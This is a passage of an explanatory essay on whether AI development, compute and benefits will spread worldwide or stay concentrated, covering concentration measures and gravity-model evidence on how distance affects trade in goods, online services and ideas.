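# Will advanced AI spread across the world or stay concentrated where it already clusters?

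## What could spread and how concentration is measured

The geography of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns where companies build AI, where the computers that run it are located, and who gains from its use. At present these places differ a good deal. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has published data on the use of Claude in more than 150 countries. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organization Epoch AI, places AI development in only a handful of countries, with the United States and China far ahead. People disagree about whether this unevenness will last. Telecommunications is a natural comparison, because trade still falls with distance even though many people expected cheap calls and data links to make location unimportant.

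The answer depends on what "AI" refers to, because the term covers at least three things that can spread separately. The first is compute, the processing capacity of the chips that train and run models. The second is the ability to build frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given date. The third is the benefits of use, such as time saved, better medical advice, and higher wages and profits. A country with cheap land and electricity can fill up with data centers that serve foreign customers and never produce a model of its own, while a country with hardly any AI chips can use AI heavily over the internet.

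### How developers make AI and how users reach it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. In the main stage, pre-training, developers run enormous quantities of text, images and audio through the model. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts. Post-training then refines the model for particular purposes, using less compute and much more human labor.

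Inference is running the finished model, for instance when someone asks it to plan a trip. A single request needs little compute, though newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, need more. The total across a billion users is large. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

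Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the US company Nvidia. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is only a rough guide to what a chip achieves in practice.

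Most users, or the companies whose products they use, rent compute through the cloud, where a provider keeps chips in its data centers and sells the use of them over the internet. The largest providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. A cloud is "public" because it is open to any customer, not because the state runs it. Customers pick a region, which is a cluster of data centers near a city, and regions differ in the chips they offer. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, uses a census from October 2023 to sort countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to inference, and a "Compute Desert" with no public-cloud AI chips.

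Developers also decide how much of a model to release. With a closed model, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The developer can refuse access to a customer or a whole country. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware, and the developer has no practical way to take them back. Capability can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can work even when the stronger model is closed.

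### Location, ownership and access

A data center can stand in one country, belong to a company in a second, and serve renters in a third. Something close to this happened in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relays a New York Times report that a company named Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips there for the Chinese technology company Alibaba, in a data center of the Malaysian group YTL. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

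The United States, a fourth country, then put Speedmatrix on its trade blacklist, and DayOne, a data center company, cut ties with it. Malaysia began advising data center operators not to host or serve seven blacklisted companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes a risk to Malaysian data center projects that count on demand from Chinese firms.

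International law does not settle which country such compute belongs to. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, write that a state may claim authority over whatever is on its territory and over its own companies wherever they operate. The users' home country may also have a claim. Whether any of these claims amounts to control depends on enforcement, existing agreements and how far the company cooperates. The researchers collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 18 percent of them by number, but 48 percent by investment value. These shares are a first estimate, because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. Even so, counting data centers only by location would understate the American position.

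Anyone who compiles statistics on compute has to choose among these meanings. Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's in its ownership data, so OpenAI barely appears as an owner, although it had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Chinese total in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) likewise excludes foreign cloud compute that Chinese companies rent, so Alibaba's use of chips in Johor would not be counted.

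The ability to build models divides along the same lines. It is located where the researchers work, it belongs to whoever owns the laboratory and the weights, and other people can use its results on the owner's terms. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and a parent company in California. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) assigns each model to the country of the main organization its authors are affiliated with. It includes models trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. Training at that threshold costs some hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a country can meet it and still be far from building a frontier model.

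The benefits of AI include gains to users where they use it and profits where its developers are based. An accountant in Nairobi who saves an hour a day with AI gains in Kenya, while part of her subscription fee becomes revenue in California. Her access depends on price, whether the developer serves her country, and language, because models tend to perform worse in languages scarce in their training data.

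### Measuring concentration

Four countries, all invented, are enough to show how the common measures work. Together they have a billion people of working age.

| Country | Working-age people | AI users, year 1 | AI users, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 40 million (40%) | 60 million (60%) |
| B | 100 million | 20 million (20%) | 40 million (40%) |
| C | 300 million | 30 million (10%) | 60 million (20%) |
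| D | 500 million | 10 million (2%) | 40 million (8%) |
| Total | 1,000 million | 100 million (10%) | 200 million (20%) |

From these numbers follow all the measures below.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of all use (A, B, C, D) | 40, 20, 30, 10% | 30, 20, 30, 20% |
| Herfindahl index | 3,000 | 2,600 |
| Usage index (A, B, C, D) | 4, 2, 1, 0.2 | 3, 2, 1, 0.4 |
| Gap between A and D | 38 points | 52 points |
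| Ratio of A to D | 20 | 7.5 |

A share is a country's part of the total. The Herfindahl index, or Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

In year 1 that comes to 40² + 20² + 30² + 10² = 3,000. Squaring gives the large shares most of the weight. The maximum is 10,000, when one country has everything. Some researchers write shares as fractions, so the maximum is 1 and our 3,000 becomes 0.30. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized countries that would produce the same index, which is 3.3 in year 1 and 3.8 in year 5.

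Competition authorities devised their concentration thresholds for companies in a market. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* sets the threshold for "highly concentrated" at 1,800. That threshold means little for countries, since four countries score at least 2,500 even with equal shares. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) applies the index to 12 countries and groups of countries, for which the lowest possible score is 833. Scores should therefore be compared only when they cover the same list of countries and groups.

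The index also doesn't account for population, so it can be very misleading. If everyone in the four countries were equally likely to use AI, the shares would match the population shares of 10, 10, 30 and 50 percent, and the index would be 3,600. That is higher than the index in year 1, when a person in A was twenty times as likely to use AI as a person in D.

The result also depends on whether one counts compute by location or by ownership. Suppose A hosts 50 percent of the four countries' compute, B and C 20 percent each, and D 10 percent. By location, the index is 3,400. If companies from A own every data center in C and half the capacity in B, then by ownership A has 80 percent, B and D have 10 percent each, and C has nothing. The index is then 6,600, although the chips are in the same places. The layer of the industry matters as much. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates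 an index across companies of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models and 10,000, the maximum, for the machines that print the most advanced chips, because a single firm makes all of those machines.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that concentration across the whole supply chain rose over time even as more organizations joined. How concentrated a group looks also depends on the measure. The 740 organizations in AI compute and hardware have an index of only 0.054 on the scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to about 18 equal firms, but the top tenth of them account for about 86 percent of the total.

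The usage index corrects for population by dividing a country's share of use by its share of the working-age population. Country A therefore scores 40 ÷ 10 = 4 in year 1, and D scores 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2. A value of 1 means that use is in proportion to population. Anthropic introduced the measure for Claude. The correction matters for India, which has the second-largest share of use of any country in Anthropic's *Economic Index Geography* but scored 0.27 in the report that introduced the index. Because the data cover only Claude, a low score can also mean that people prefer a competitor.

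The last two measures compare a pair of countries directly. The absolute gap is the higher rate of use minus the lower, in percentage points, and the ratio is the higher rate divided by the lower. Between years 1 and 5, D's rate quadruples while A's grows by half, so the ratio falls from 20 to 7.5. But A's rate rises by 20 percentage points and D's by only 6, so the gap widens from 38 points to 52. The same figures can therefore support either an optimistic or a pessimistic reading.

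Public health researchers have argued for years over two measures of inequality, the gap between groups and the ratio between them. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, on health care for mothers and children, treats the two as complementary rather than inconsistent. How often they disagree depends on the groups' starting rates. *Measuring health disparities* calculates what happens when the rates in two groups rise by random amounts. The gap and the ratio move in the same direction 97 percent of the time if the groups start at 20 and 19 percent, but only half the time if they start at 20 and 0.1 percent. A new technology usually starts out like the second case, with a few countries well ahead and many near zero.

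The ratio also depends on whether one counts users or non-users. The share of people without AI in D was 1.6 times that in A in year 1 and 2.3 times in year 5, so by that measure D has fallen further behind. The gap cannot widen forever, because no country can pass 100 percent, but it can widen in the early years whether or not the technology eventually reaches everyone.

### Reasons to expect spread and reasons to expect clustering

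Advanced AI could spread because copying a model costs little more than the storage it takes up, even though training a frontier model is very expensive. People can use a model over the internet, and if its weights are open, they don't need the developer's permission. Latecomers can also learn cheaply from leaders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who used distillation to fine-tune highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, and it concludes that less well-resourced groups can increasingly develop and deploy powerful systems. Advanced chips may spread too. One explanation that Lehdonvirta and colleagues consider for the American lead in these chips is that new ones may go first to the United States, where Nvidia's distribution is strongest, and reach more distant markets later.

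Copying a model is nearly free, but running it takes chips and electricity every time, and reasoning models use more of both. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so by itself it lets followers catch up but not take the lead.

People who expect AI to stay clustered point to how it is made and to earlier industries. Film companies gathered in Hollywood and carmakers in Detroit, though films and cars were sold around the world. Large fixed costs favor whoever can spread them over the most customers, and Akimitsu cites work by Korinek and Vipra on how scale in compute, data and talent pushes the making of models toward a few firms. Skilled people also learn from colleagues nearby. Lehdonvirta and colleagues contrast their own explanation, delay, with a similar mechanism in which early demand in one place attracts chips, scale makes that place cheaper to supply, and the lead sustains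 itself. The gains from using AI might also cluster if firms in rich countries have the skills and capital to adopt it sooner. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* raises this possibility when it discusses uneven early adoption alongside electrification and the internal combustion engine.

Economies of scale, however, have not so far reduced the field to one company. Akimitsu finds the use of frontier models spread over about a dozen providers. This spread across companies does not show a spread across countries, because a dozen providers could all have their offices in two countries.

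Both sides agree that copying a model costs little, but they disagree about how much of the value comes with the copy. If a downloaded model provides most of the value by itself, a clinic in a poor country gains nearly as much from it as a hospital in a rich one. If the value depends on plentiful chips, trained staff and firms that have reorganized around AI, the gains will go to the places that have them, and these are much harder to copy. The outcome also depends on how much being behind matters. A country whose best available model is a year behind the frontier may lose almost nothing in translation or bookkeeping but a great deal in cyber defense or drug research.

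## Why distance still reduces trade in goods

Economists have measured the effects of distance for longer than those of any other force that could keep AI concentrated, mostly with data on trade in goods. Their main tool is the gravity equation, which predicts the trade between two countries from the sizes of their economies and the distance between them. Jan Tinbergen (1962) is usually credited with introducing it in *Shaping the World Economy*, though Capoani (2023), in *Review of the gravity model*, argues that Walter Isard did so first, in 1954.

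### The gravity equation

In its simplest form the equation is

Xᵢⱼ = A × Yᵢ × Yⱼ / Dᵢⱼ^θ

Here Xᵢⱼ is the value of exports from country i to country j, Yᵢ and Yⱼ are the two countries' gross domestic products (GDPs), Dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and A is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent θ is the distance elasticity without its minus sign, so if θ is 0.9, one percent more distance goes with about 0.9 percent less trade. The name comes from Newton's law of gravity, which has masses in place of GDPs and a θ of exactly 2. Economists' estimates of θ from trade data are usually near 1.

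The size terms fit very well. *Gravity Equations* (Head and Mayer, 2013) examines Japan's trade with the members of the European Union, which are all about equally far from Japan and apply the same tariffs to its goods. In 2006, a member with one percent more GDP bought 1.00 percent more from Japan and sold it 1.03 percent more. Distance fits less closely. For France's imports in the same year, *What separates us* (Head and Mayer, 2013) finds a distance elasticity of -0.89 across all partners, but distance explains only a fifth of the variation after imports are divided by GDP. Among partners in the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the elasticity is -1.00 and distance explains 70 percent of the variation.

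The simple equation has a flaw, which is that it treats each pair of countries as if the rest of the world did not exist. The economist Paul Krugman illustrated the problem by imagining two small countries moved from the middle of Europe to Mars. The distance between them is the same as before, but they would surely trade more with each other, because everyone else is now so far away. Anderson and van Wincoop (2003), in *Gravity with Gravitas*, derived an equation that takes this into account:

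Xᵢⱼ = (Yᵢ × Yⱼ / Yᵂ) × (tᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ × Pⱼ))^(1−σ)

Yᵂ is the income of the whole world. The trade cost tᵢⱼ is the price of a good on arrival divided by its price at the factory, so a value of 1.2 means selling abroad adds 20 percent to the price. It covers freight and the costs of information, design and regulation. Pᵢ and Pⱼ, which Anderson and van Wincoop call "multilateral resistance", are averages of the barriers each country faces with all its partners. σ measures how readily buyers switch between goods from different places. It is greater than 1, so the exponent is negative, and trade falls when the barrier between two countries rises relative to their barriers with everyone else.

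The correction can change results greatly. The economist John McCallum found that Canadian provinces traded 22 times as much with one another as with US states in 1988, after allowing for size and distance. The simple equation gave a ratio of 16.4 on 1993 data, and Anderson and van Wincoop's correction reduced it to 10.7. Even the corrected ratio mostly reflects how small Canada is. A province has few customers at home, so a barrier at the US border sharply raises the average barrier it faces and pushes it to trade more with other provinces. This effect multiplied trade among the provinces by about six. The border also cut trade between the two countries by 44 percent, so the ratio is 6 divided by 0.56, or 10.7.

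Accounting for multilateral resistance makes the estimated effect of distance larger. When Head and Mayer applied the simple equation to simulated data with a true elasticity of -1, their estimates averaged only -0.84. The 1,835 published estimates they collected show a similar difference, averaging -0.93 overall and -1.1 among the 328 that account for multilateral resistance in some way.

### A century of estimates

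That collection extends the one in Disdier and Head's *The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade* (2008), which is still the standard reference. Disdier and Head gathered 1,467 estimates from 103 papers, with trade data from 1870 to 2001. They found the papers by searching an economics literature database and adding articles from three leading journals. All but one of the estimates were negative, and the average elasticity was about -0.9.

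At that value, doubling the distance cuts trade by about 46 percent (2^(−0.9) ≈ 0.54), and increasing it tenfold cuts trade by 87 percent. But nine-tenths of the estimates lie between −0.28 and −1.55, so doubling the distance could cut trade by anywhere from 18 to 66 percent. Disdier and Head attribute only about 2 percent of the variation among estimates to chance, and the rest to differences in data and methods. For example, samples without any rich countries tend to show a much stronger distance effect, which they think is due to worse transport infrastructure.

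Surprisingly, the effect of distance weakened slightly between 1870 and 1950, then began to strengthen. Estimates from data before 1970 averaged -0.63, those from the 1970s -0.90, and those from 1990 onward -0.95. Later studies also used different countries and techniques, but the increase remained after Disdier and Head adjusted for some twenty features of each estimate, including whether it covered a single continent and whether it controlled for a common language. They also found little sign that journals had favored large effects, perhaps because most of the papers were about something else and included distance only as a control.

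Distance still reduces trade in goods, although popular forecasts in the 1990s suggested it would lose its importance. In 1997 Frances Cairncross, a journalist at *The Economist*, published *The Death of Distance*, on how the communications revolution would change people's lives. Kenichi Ohmae had already written *The Borderless World*. Renato Ruggiero, then head of the World Trade Organization, spoke in 1997 of a new economy and "its increasing indifference to geography, time and borders". Such forecasts were already old. Head and Mayer quote George Orwell, who complained in 1944 that writers kept repeating "the abolition of distance", a phrase already fashionable before 1914.

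Head and Mayer calculated what trade would have looked like in 2011 if foreign goods had been as easy to get and as appealing as domestic ones. Each country would have bought from every other in proportion to the seller's output. Imports would have been 92 percent of world GDP, but they were only 30 percent. Less than a fifth of trade would have traveled under 5,000 kilometers, compared with the actual share of about 60 percent. Goods traveled farther in 1950 than in 2000.

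### Freight, time and everything else

Freight costs are too small to explain why distance reduces trade as much as it does. In Anderson and van Wincoop's equation, the distance effect is how fast trade costs rise with distance multiplied by how strongly buyers react to those costs, which is σ − 1. Disdier and Head quote estimates of σ between 4.8 and 6.9, so an elasticity of -0.9 requires the price on arrival to rise by roughly 11 to 18 percent every time the distance doubles. Yet 80 percent of US shipments by value are in industries where transport costs less than 4 percent of what the goods are worth. The economist Gene Grossman similarly concluded that the distance effect is about ten times too large for shipping costs to explain. So a product with no freight cost, such as access to an AI model over the internet, avoids only a small part of the distance effect.

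Distance also reduces trade because shipping takes time. A factory that keeps few parts in stock can't wait six weeks for a ship, and a fashion retailer that waits that long may miss the season. Disdier and Head cite work suggesting that time matters more than it used to, because more firms rely on just-in-time deliveries and people with higher incomes value their time more. This could explain why the distance effect rose even as transport improved. Little of this applies to a product that arrives in seconds, although a customer who needs help from the supplier's engineers may still have to wait for their working day to start.

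Lack of information is a more promising explanation of why distance matters for products that don't need shipping. Before importing, a buyer has to learn that a supplier exists, judge its quality and understand the import rules. Firms know more about nearby markets, and learning about distant ones can have a large upfront cost. That cost depends on the product. Someone who wants a chatbot has already heard of ChatGPT, but a hospital choosing a system to read X-rays has to find out which ones work on its machines and its patients. Cheap communication should have reduced these costs, so lack of information alone doesn't easily explain why the effect of distance on trade did not shrink.

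Trust matters wherever one side has to pay or deliver first. If a foreign supplier cheats, going to court is slow and expensive, so firms prefer partners they know or whose reputation they can check. Head and Mayer point to the lasting effects of past wars as one source of resistance to trade. Trust matters at least as much for AI as for goods, since a bank or a ministry that uses a foreign model may be sending it confidential data. But trust is only loosely related to distance. The trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati noted that a shared border can create hostility, as between India and Pakistan, and that distant allies can trade a lot.

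Shared tastes may also help explain why distance reduces trade. People tend to like what nearby producers have long made, and these preferences developed separately when trade was expensive. Head and Mayer think that high trade costs in the past created differences in taste and knowledge that still shape trade after the costs have fallen. Grossman also suspected that unfamiliarity and cultural differences play a role, and the distance effect that Blum and Goldfarb found for digital goods fits that view. A model that writes well in English but poorly in Amharic would face the same obstacle in Ethiopia, however fast the internet connection.

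Exporters often find customers through business networks of relatives, former colleagues or members of the same diaspora, who can pass on information and vouch for strangers. Head and Mayer discuss work by Rauch and Trindade built on the idea that trade is more likely when the exporter's manager and the importer share an ethnicity. Old political ties seem to work in a similar way. In estimates that account for multilateral resistance, countries with a colonial link trade about twice as much as other pairs, and countries with a common language about one and a half times as much. Such networks could matter for AI sold to companies through consultants and local partners, but much less for an app that anyone can download.

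None of these explanations is proven, and most are hard to measure. They also have to explain why the effect of distance lasted as costs fell. Disdier and Head cite a study by Berthelon and Freund in which the changing mix of industries made almost no difference, which is evidence against explaining it by a shift toward goods that are costly to move. Duranton and Storper suggest instead that firms respond to cheaper transport by trading more sophisticated goods within the same industry, which take more effort to buy and sell. If so, better technology changes what people trade over long distances without making distance unimportant. AI could follow the same path if basic access becomes nearly free and spending shifts to systems that engineers build around one customer's business.

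### Whether the puzzle comes from the method

Some economists think the growing effect of distance on trade is partly a statistical illusion. The usual technique uses the logarithm of trade, and zero has no logarithm, so researchers drop every pair of countries that do not trade. Many more pairs traded nothing in 1950 than do today. If distance kept those pairs from trading, the early samples left out the cases where it mattered most, and early estimates would be too small. As more pairs began to trade, this bias would shrink and the distance effect would seem to grow. Felbermayr and Kohler found that the effect fell over time instead of rising when they used a method that keeps the pairs that do not trade. Disdier and Head accept that this bias may explain the rise, but it would not explain why the effect is so large.

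The Poisson method, which many trade economists now prefer, also keeps the zeros. It uses trade itself instead of its logarithm and is more reliable when some observations are much noisier than others. When Disdier and Head wrote, it seemed to produce much smaller distance effects, but they had only four Poisson estimates, all from one paper.

*A simple solution to the distance puzzle in international trade* (Yotov, 2012) raises a deeper objection. Trade between two countries depends on their barriers relative to other barriers, as in Anderson and van Wincoop's equation. Suppose all international trade costs fall by a tenth while costs within countries stay the same. Everyone buys more from abroad, but the pattern among foreign suppliers doesn't change, so a researcher who looks only at international trade won't detect the fall in costs. When Yotov added each country's sales to itself as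 a point of comparison, the distance effect fell steadily over time. Los and IJtsma report the same result in *The Death of the Distance Puzzle*.

Borchert and Yotov (2016), in *Distance, Globalization, and International Trade*, show how much this choice matters, using manufacturing trade in 69 countries:

| Distance elasticity | 1986 | 1996 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade only | -0.70 | -0.60 | -0.78 |
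| With domestic trade included | -0.78 | -0.73 | -0.69 |

The second row resolves the puzzle about the trend, but the effect of distance is still large. Doubling the distance cut trade by 42 percent in 1986 and by 38 percent in 2006, after the end of the Cold War, the rise of China and the arrival of the internet. There is also some doubt about whether the effect of distance itself fell. Only international sales cross borders, so a general drop in the cost of crossing them can show up in this comparison as a weaker effect of distance. When Bergstrand and colleagues measured the effect of borders separately, they found that it had fallen steadily, as Yotov (2021) recounts in *The Variation of Gravity within Countries*.

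Poor countries also benefited least from better transport and communications. In Borchert and Yotov's data, the distance effect fell most for middle-income countries and, among individual countries, for China. It fell little or not at all for some of the poorest, such as Malawi, Niger and Nepal. *The Distance Puzzle and Low-Income Countries* (Carrère, de Melo and Wilson, 2011) reaches a similar finding by other methods. In its data on 124 countries, the distance effect rose by about 18 percent between 1970 and 2006 for low-income countries, while the puzzle disappeared for trade among richer ones. The two studies disagree about the general trend, so their agreement on poor countries is stronger evidence than either result alone.

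The most recent update of the meta-analysis is an undergraduate thesis, *The Persistence of the Distance Effect in Trade* (Dhanani, 2026). It combines Disdier and Head's data with 94 newer papers, for a total of 2,700 estimates from 197 studies. The estimates show no decline in the distance effect, and recent ones cluster between -1.0 and -0.6. Poisson estimates are not systematically smaller, although the first few had suggested they were. This is good evidence that distance still matters a lot. It is weaker evidence on whether the effect has declined, because most gravity studies leave out domestic trade, and averaging more of them doesn't fix the omission Yotov objected to.

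### Distance effects and concentration

All of these estimates take country sizes as given. Anderson and van Wincoop assume that each region produces a fixed supply of its own good, and their equation predicts where that supply goes. The equation can't explain why one region produces a thousand times as much as another, which is half of the question for AI.

Suppose that, of the four invented countries A, B, C and D, A makes all the AI and sells it to everyone, itself included, in proportion to their incomes. Sales don't fall with distance, so the distance elasticity is zero, and production is as concentrated as it can be, with a Herfindahl index of 10,000. Now suppose that all four make equal amounts and sell mainly to their neighbors. The distance effect is strong, but the index is at its minimum of 2,500.

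Easier trade can spread the use of a product while concentrating its production. Where selling at a distance is expensive, local producers have some protection from larger rivals abroad, so a country may keep an industry that could not survive open competition. If that cost disappears, customers everywhere can buy from the best producer, which may take most of the market if high fixed costs favor large firms. So if distance hardly matters for AI, users in remote countries would benefit, but developers there could find it harder to build a competing model.

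## Distance in online services and the flow of ideas

If freight accounts for so little of the distance effect, much of the effect should remain when nobody ships anything. Websites gave economists an early way to test this, because an American pays no more to open a page from Australia than one from Canada.

### Websites and video games

Blum and Goldfarb (2006), in *Does the internet defy the law of gravity?*, used a gravity equation to estimate how Americans' visits to foreign websites vary with distance. They controlled for language, income and the number of immigrants from each country, among other things. For products that depend on taste, such as music, games and pornography, one percent more distance went with 3.25 percent fewer visits. Distance had no statistically detectable effect for products that don't depend on taste, such as software. The likely reason, Goldfarb writes in *Geography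 and the Internet*, is that people in nearby countries tend to have similar tastes.

That estimate is hard to believe as a general rule. An elasticity of -3.25 means that doubling the distance cuts visits by 89 percent, compared with a typical 46 percent cut in trade for goods. Alaveras and Martens (2015), in *International Trade in Online Services*, note that the data cover only American users, who live far from most other countries, and that the effect is much weaker in some of Blum and Goldfarb's other specifications. The contrast between the two kinds of product is probably a better guide than the number. A tool that writes spreadsheet formulas is close to software, while a chatbot people use for company may be closer to music.

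Alaveras and Martens used broader data, covering page views of 651,000 websites by users in 39 countries over three months of 2014. Page views fell by about 0.35 percent for each 1 percent increase in distance, so doubling the distance meant 22 percent less traffic. National borders mattered far more. After allowing for distance and language, people were 110 times as likely to click on a site from their own country as on a foreign one. A similar study of goods bought online in the EU found a factor of 16.

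Part of that preference for domestic sites may come from the method. Alaveras and Martens had no register of where websites were from, so they assigned most of them to the country that supplied most of their visitors. A Belgian site with a mainly French audience would count as French, and its French visitors as domestic. This pushes the estimate up, but it shouldn't overturn the result, because the assignments matched the country code in the web address about 90 percent of the time for sites that had one.

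In the same data, supply was concentrated even though distance had only a weak effect. About half of all page views went to sites based in the United States. In the EU, American sites had 54 percent of the traffic, domestic sites 42 percent, and sites from everywhere else 4 percent. Fewer than one percent of the websites Europeans used had visitors in every member state, yet those sites accounted for almost half of the page views. Local suppliers kept users in real estate, job search, government services and banking, while search and social networking services easily attracted users in other countries.

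Games sold by download give a cleaner test, because every sale has a price and a buyer. *Why the Digital World Isn't Flat* (Watabe, 2026) describes a study of more than 6,000 games on Steam, the largest online store for PC games. Each doubling of the distance between the developer's country and the buyer's country reduced sales by about 7 percent (an elasticity of about -0.1). Publishers didn't charge distant customers more, so the difference came from buyers' choices.

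Watabe attributes the remaining effect to information and taste. Distance mattered more for new games than for older ones, as one would expect if reviews and word of mouth take time to spread. It also mattered more for text-heavy role-playing games than for action games, even when the text had been translated. A common language did not remove the effect of distance.

### Services that companies and consumers buy abroad

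Official trade statistics cover a much wider range of services, including insurance, consulting, tourism and freight. Grewal (2023), in *Does Gravity Matter for Trade in Intermediate Services?*, used them to study the imports of 48 mostly rich economies from 2010 to 2019. Grewal estimated how much each pair of countries traded beyond what their overall imports and exports would predict, then related that amount to distance, language, borders and time zones. The distance elasticity was -0.44 for final services, which mostly go to consumers, and about -0.52 for intermediate services, which companies buy as inputs.

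Freight and tourism involve travel, but they don't explain the result, because the elasticity was still between -0.51 and -0.53 for the category that excludes them. This effect is about half of Disdier and Head's average for goods, although Grewal calls it similar to the effect for goods. It is closer to Borchert and Yotov's estimates for manufactured goods, which come from more comparable methods.

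| What crosses the border | Distance elasticity | Effect of doubling the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Goods, average of published estimates | -0.9 | -46% |
| Services bought by companies | -0.52 | -30% |
| Services bought mainly by consumers | -0.44 | -26% |
| Website page views, 39 countries | -0.35 | -22% |
| Downloaded PC games | about -0.1 | -7% |
| Software websites, US users | none detected | none detected |
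| Taste-dependent websites, US users | -3.25 | -89% |

Except in the last row, the effect gets weaker as the product gets more standardized and needs less contact between buyer and seller. Grewal suggests that distance hurts consulting and accounting more than consumer services because they require people to work together at the same time. The evidence for this is weak. The extra sensitivity of business services was no longer statistically significant when Grewal let each hour of time difference have its own effect. The statistics also don't record who used a service, so Grewal had to divide each category between companies and consumers using the same shares for every country.

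AI systems that engineers build around one customer's business would probably most resemble the company services in this table, while chatbot subscriptions would probably be more like the downloaded games.

### What eBay changed

eBay can make it easier to find a seller and decide whether to trust them, but the goods still have to be shipped. Lendle, Olarreaga and colleagues (2016), in *There Goes Gravity*, compared trade on eBay with total trade among the same 61 countries and in the same basket of goods. The effect of distance was on average 65 percent smaller on eBay. If the elasticity of offline trade with respect to distance were the usual -0.9, the elasticity on eBay would be about -0.3, and doubling the distance would cut eBay trade by roughly 20 percent.

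Lendle and colleagues attribute the difference to lower search costs, and their results fit that explanation. eBay reduced the distance effect more for products that vary a lot from seller to seller, for countries that speak different languages, and where corruption was high in the exporting country. eBay's seller ratings reduced the effect further. This is some of the best evidence that information and trust account for much of the distance effect in goods. But the study compares two groups of traders, and eBay shoppers may be more willing than the average importer to buy from a stranger far away.

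A change to eBay's translation software in 2014 came closer to an experiment. Until then the site had used Microsoft's Bing Translator for search queries and item titles. It switched to its own machine-learning system, which was moderately better. At least two of three linguists accepted 91 percent of its translations of the 500 most common queries, compared with 84 percent of Bing's.

Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), in *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, found that eBay's new translation system raised exports on the platform by 10.9 percent. They compared the change in US sales to Spanish-speaking Latin America, where buyers got the new translations, with the change in sales to countries without them. American sellers with limited stock might have diverted goods from those other countries to Latin America, which would exaggerate the gain, so the researchers also made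 a comparison with US exports to the same Latin American countries outside eBay. The results were similar.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. In a working paper with the same title, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018) had estimated it at 17.5 to 20.9 percent, depending on how many months they included. The gains were larger for items with longer titles, cheaper items and inexperienced buyers, all cases where trouble understanding a listing is more likely to deter a buyer.

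In MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, Brynjolfsson compares the gain to making the world 26 percent smaller. That implies a distance elasticity of about -0.34 for the goods on eBay, close to what Lendle and colleagues' findings suggest. With the elasticity of -0.9 typical of ordinary trade, the same gain would be equivalent to making the world only 11 percent smaller. Brynjolfsson also warns against generalizing, because eBay's users didn't have to change anything to benefit, while most uses of AI require companies to reorganize first.

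So AI can itself lower one of the barriers that make distance matter, but it's less clear who gains. The main comparison measured only what Americans sold to Latin America, so it can't show whether better translation also helped Latin American sellers find American customers.

### How economists trace ideas

Ideas don't need shipping either, but they rarely leave a record when they move. Patents are an exception, since each one cites earlier patents on related inventions. Economists treat a citation as a sign that the later inventor learned something from the earlier one. The sign is imperfect because patent examiners add some citations to patents the inventor may never have seen.

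Patent citations cluster geographically, but this is weak evidence that ideas spread more easily over short distances, because industries cluster too. A chip patent from Silicon Valley will get many citations from Silicon Valley because many chip designers work there. To account for this, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, matched each patent that cited an earlier one with a control patent from the same technology class and about the same date that did not cite the earlier patent. The number of controls from nearby shows how many citations would come from nearby if location made no difference to who learns from whom.

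Suppose that 100 patents cite an invention made in Boston, and 15 of them come from Boston. If 5 of the 100 control patents also come from Boston, the concentration of the industry accounts for 5 of the 15, and the other 10 are evidence of local learning. Jaffe and his colleagues left out companies' citations to their own patents, since those don't show knowledge passing to anyone else. They found that patents citing an American patent were more likely than the controls to come from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the patent they cited. This effect faded slowly.

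The result depends on how closely the controls match. A patent class can be broad, and if Boston specializes in one part of it, controls from the rest of the class will understate how many related inventors work there. When Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005) repeated the exercise with narrower categories, most of the clustering within states and cities disappeared, but the clustering within countries remained. The evidence that ideas have some difficulty crossing national borders is therefore stronger than the evidence that they stay within a city.

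### Citations of AI patents

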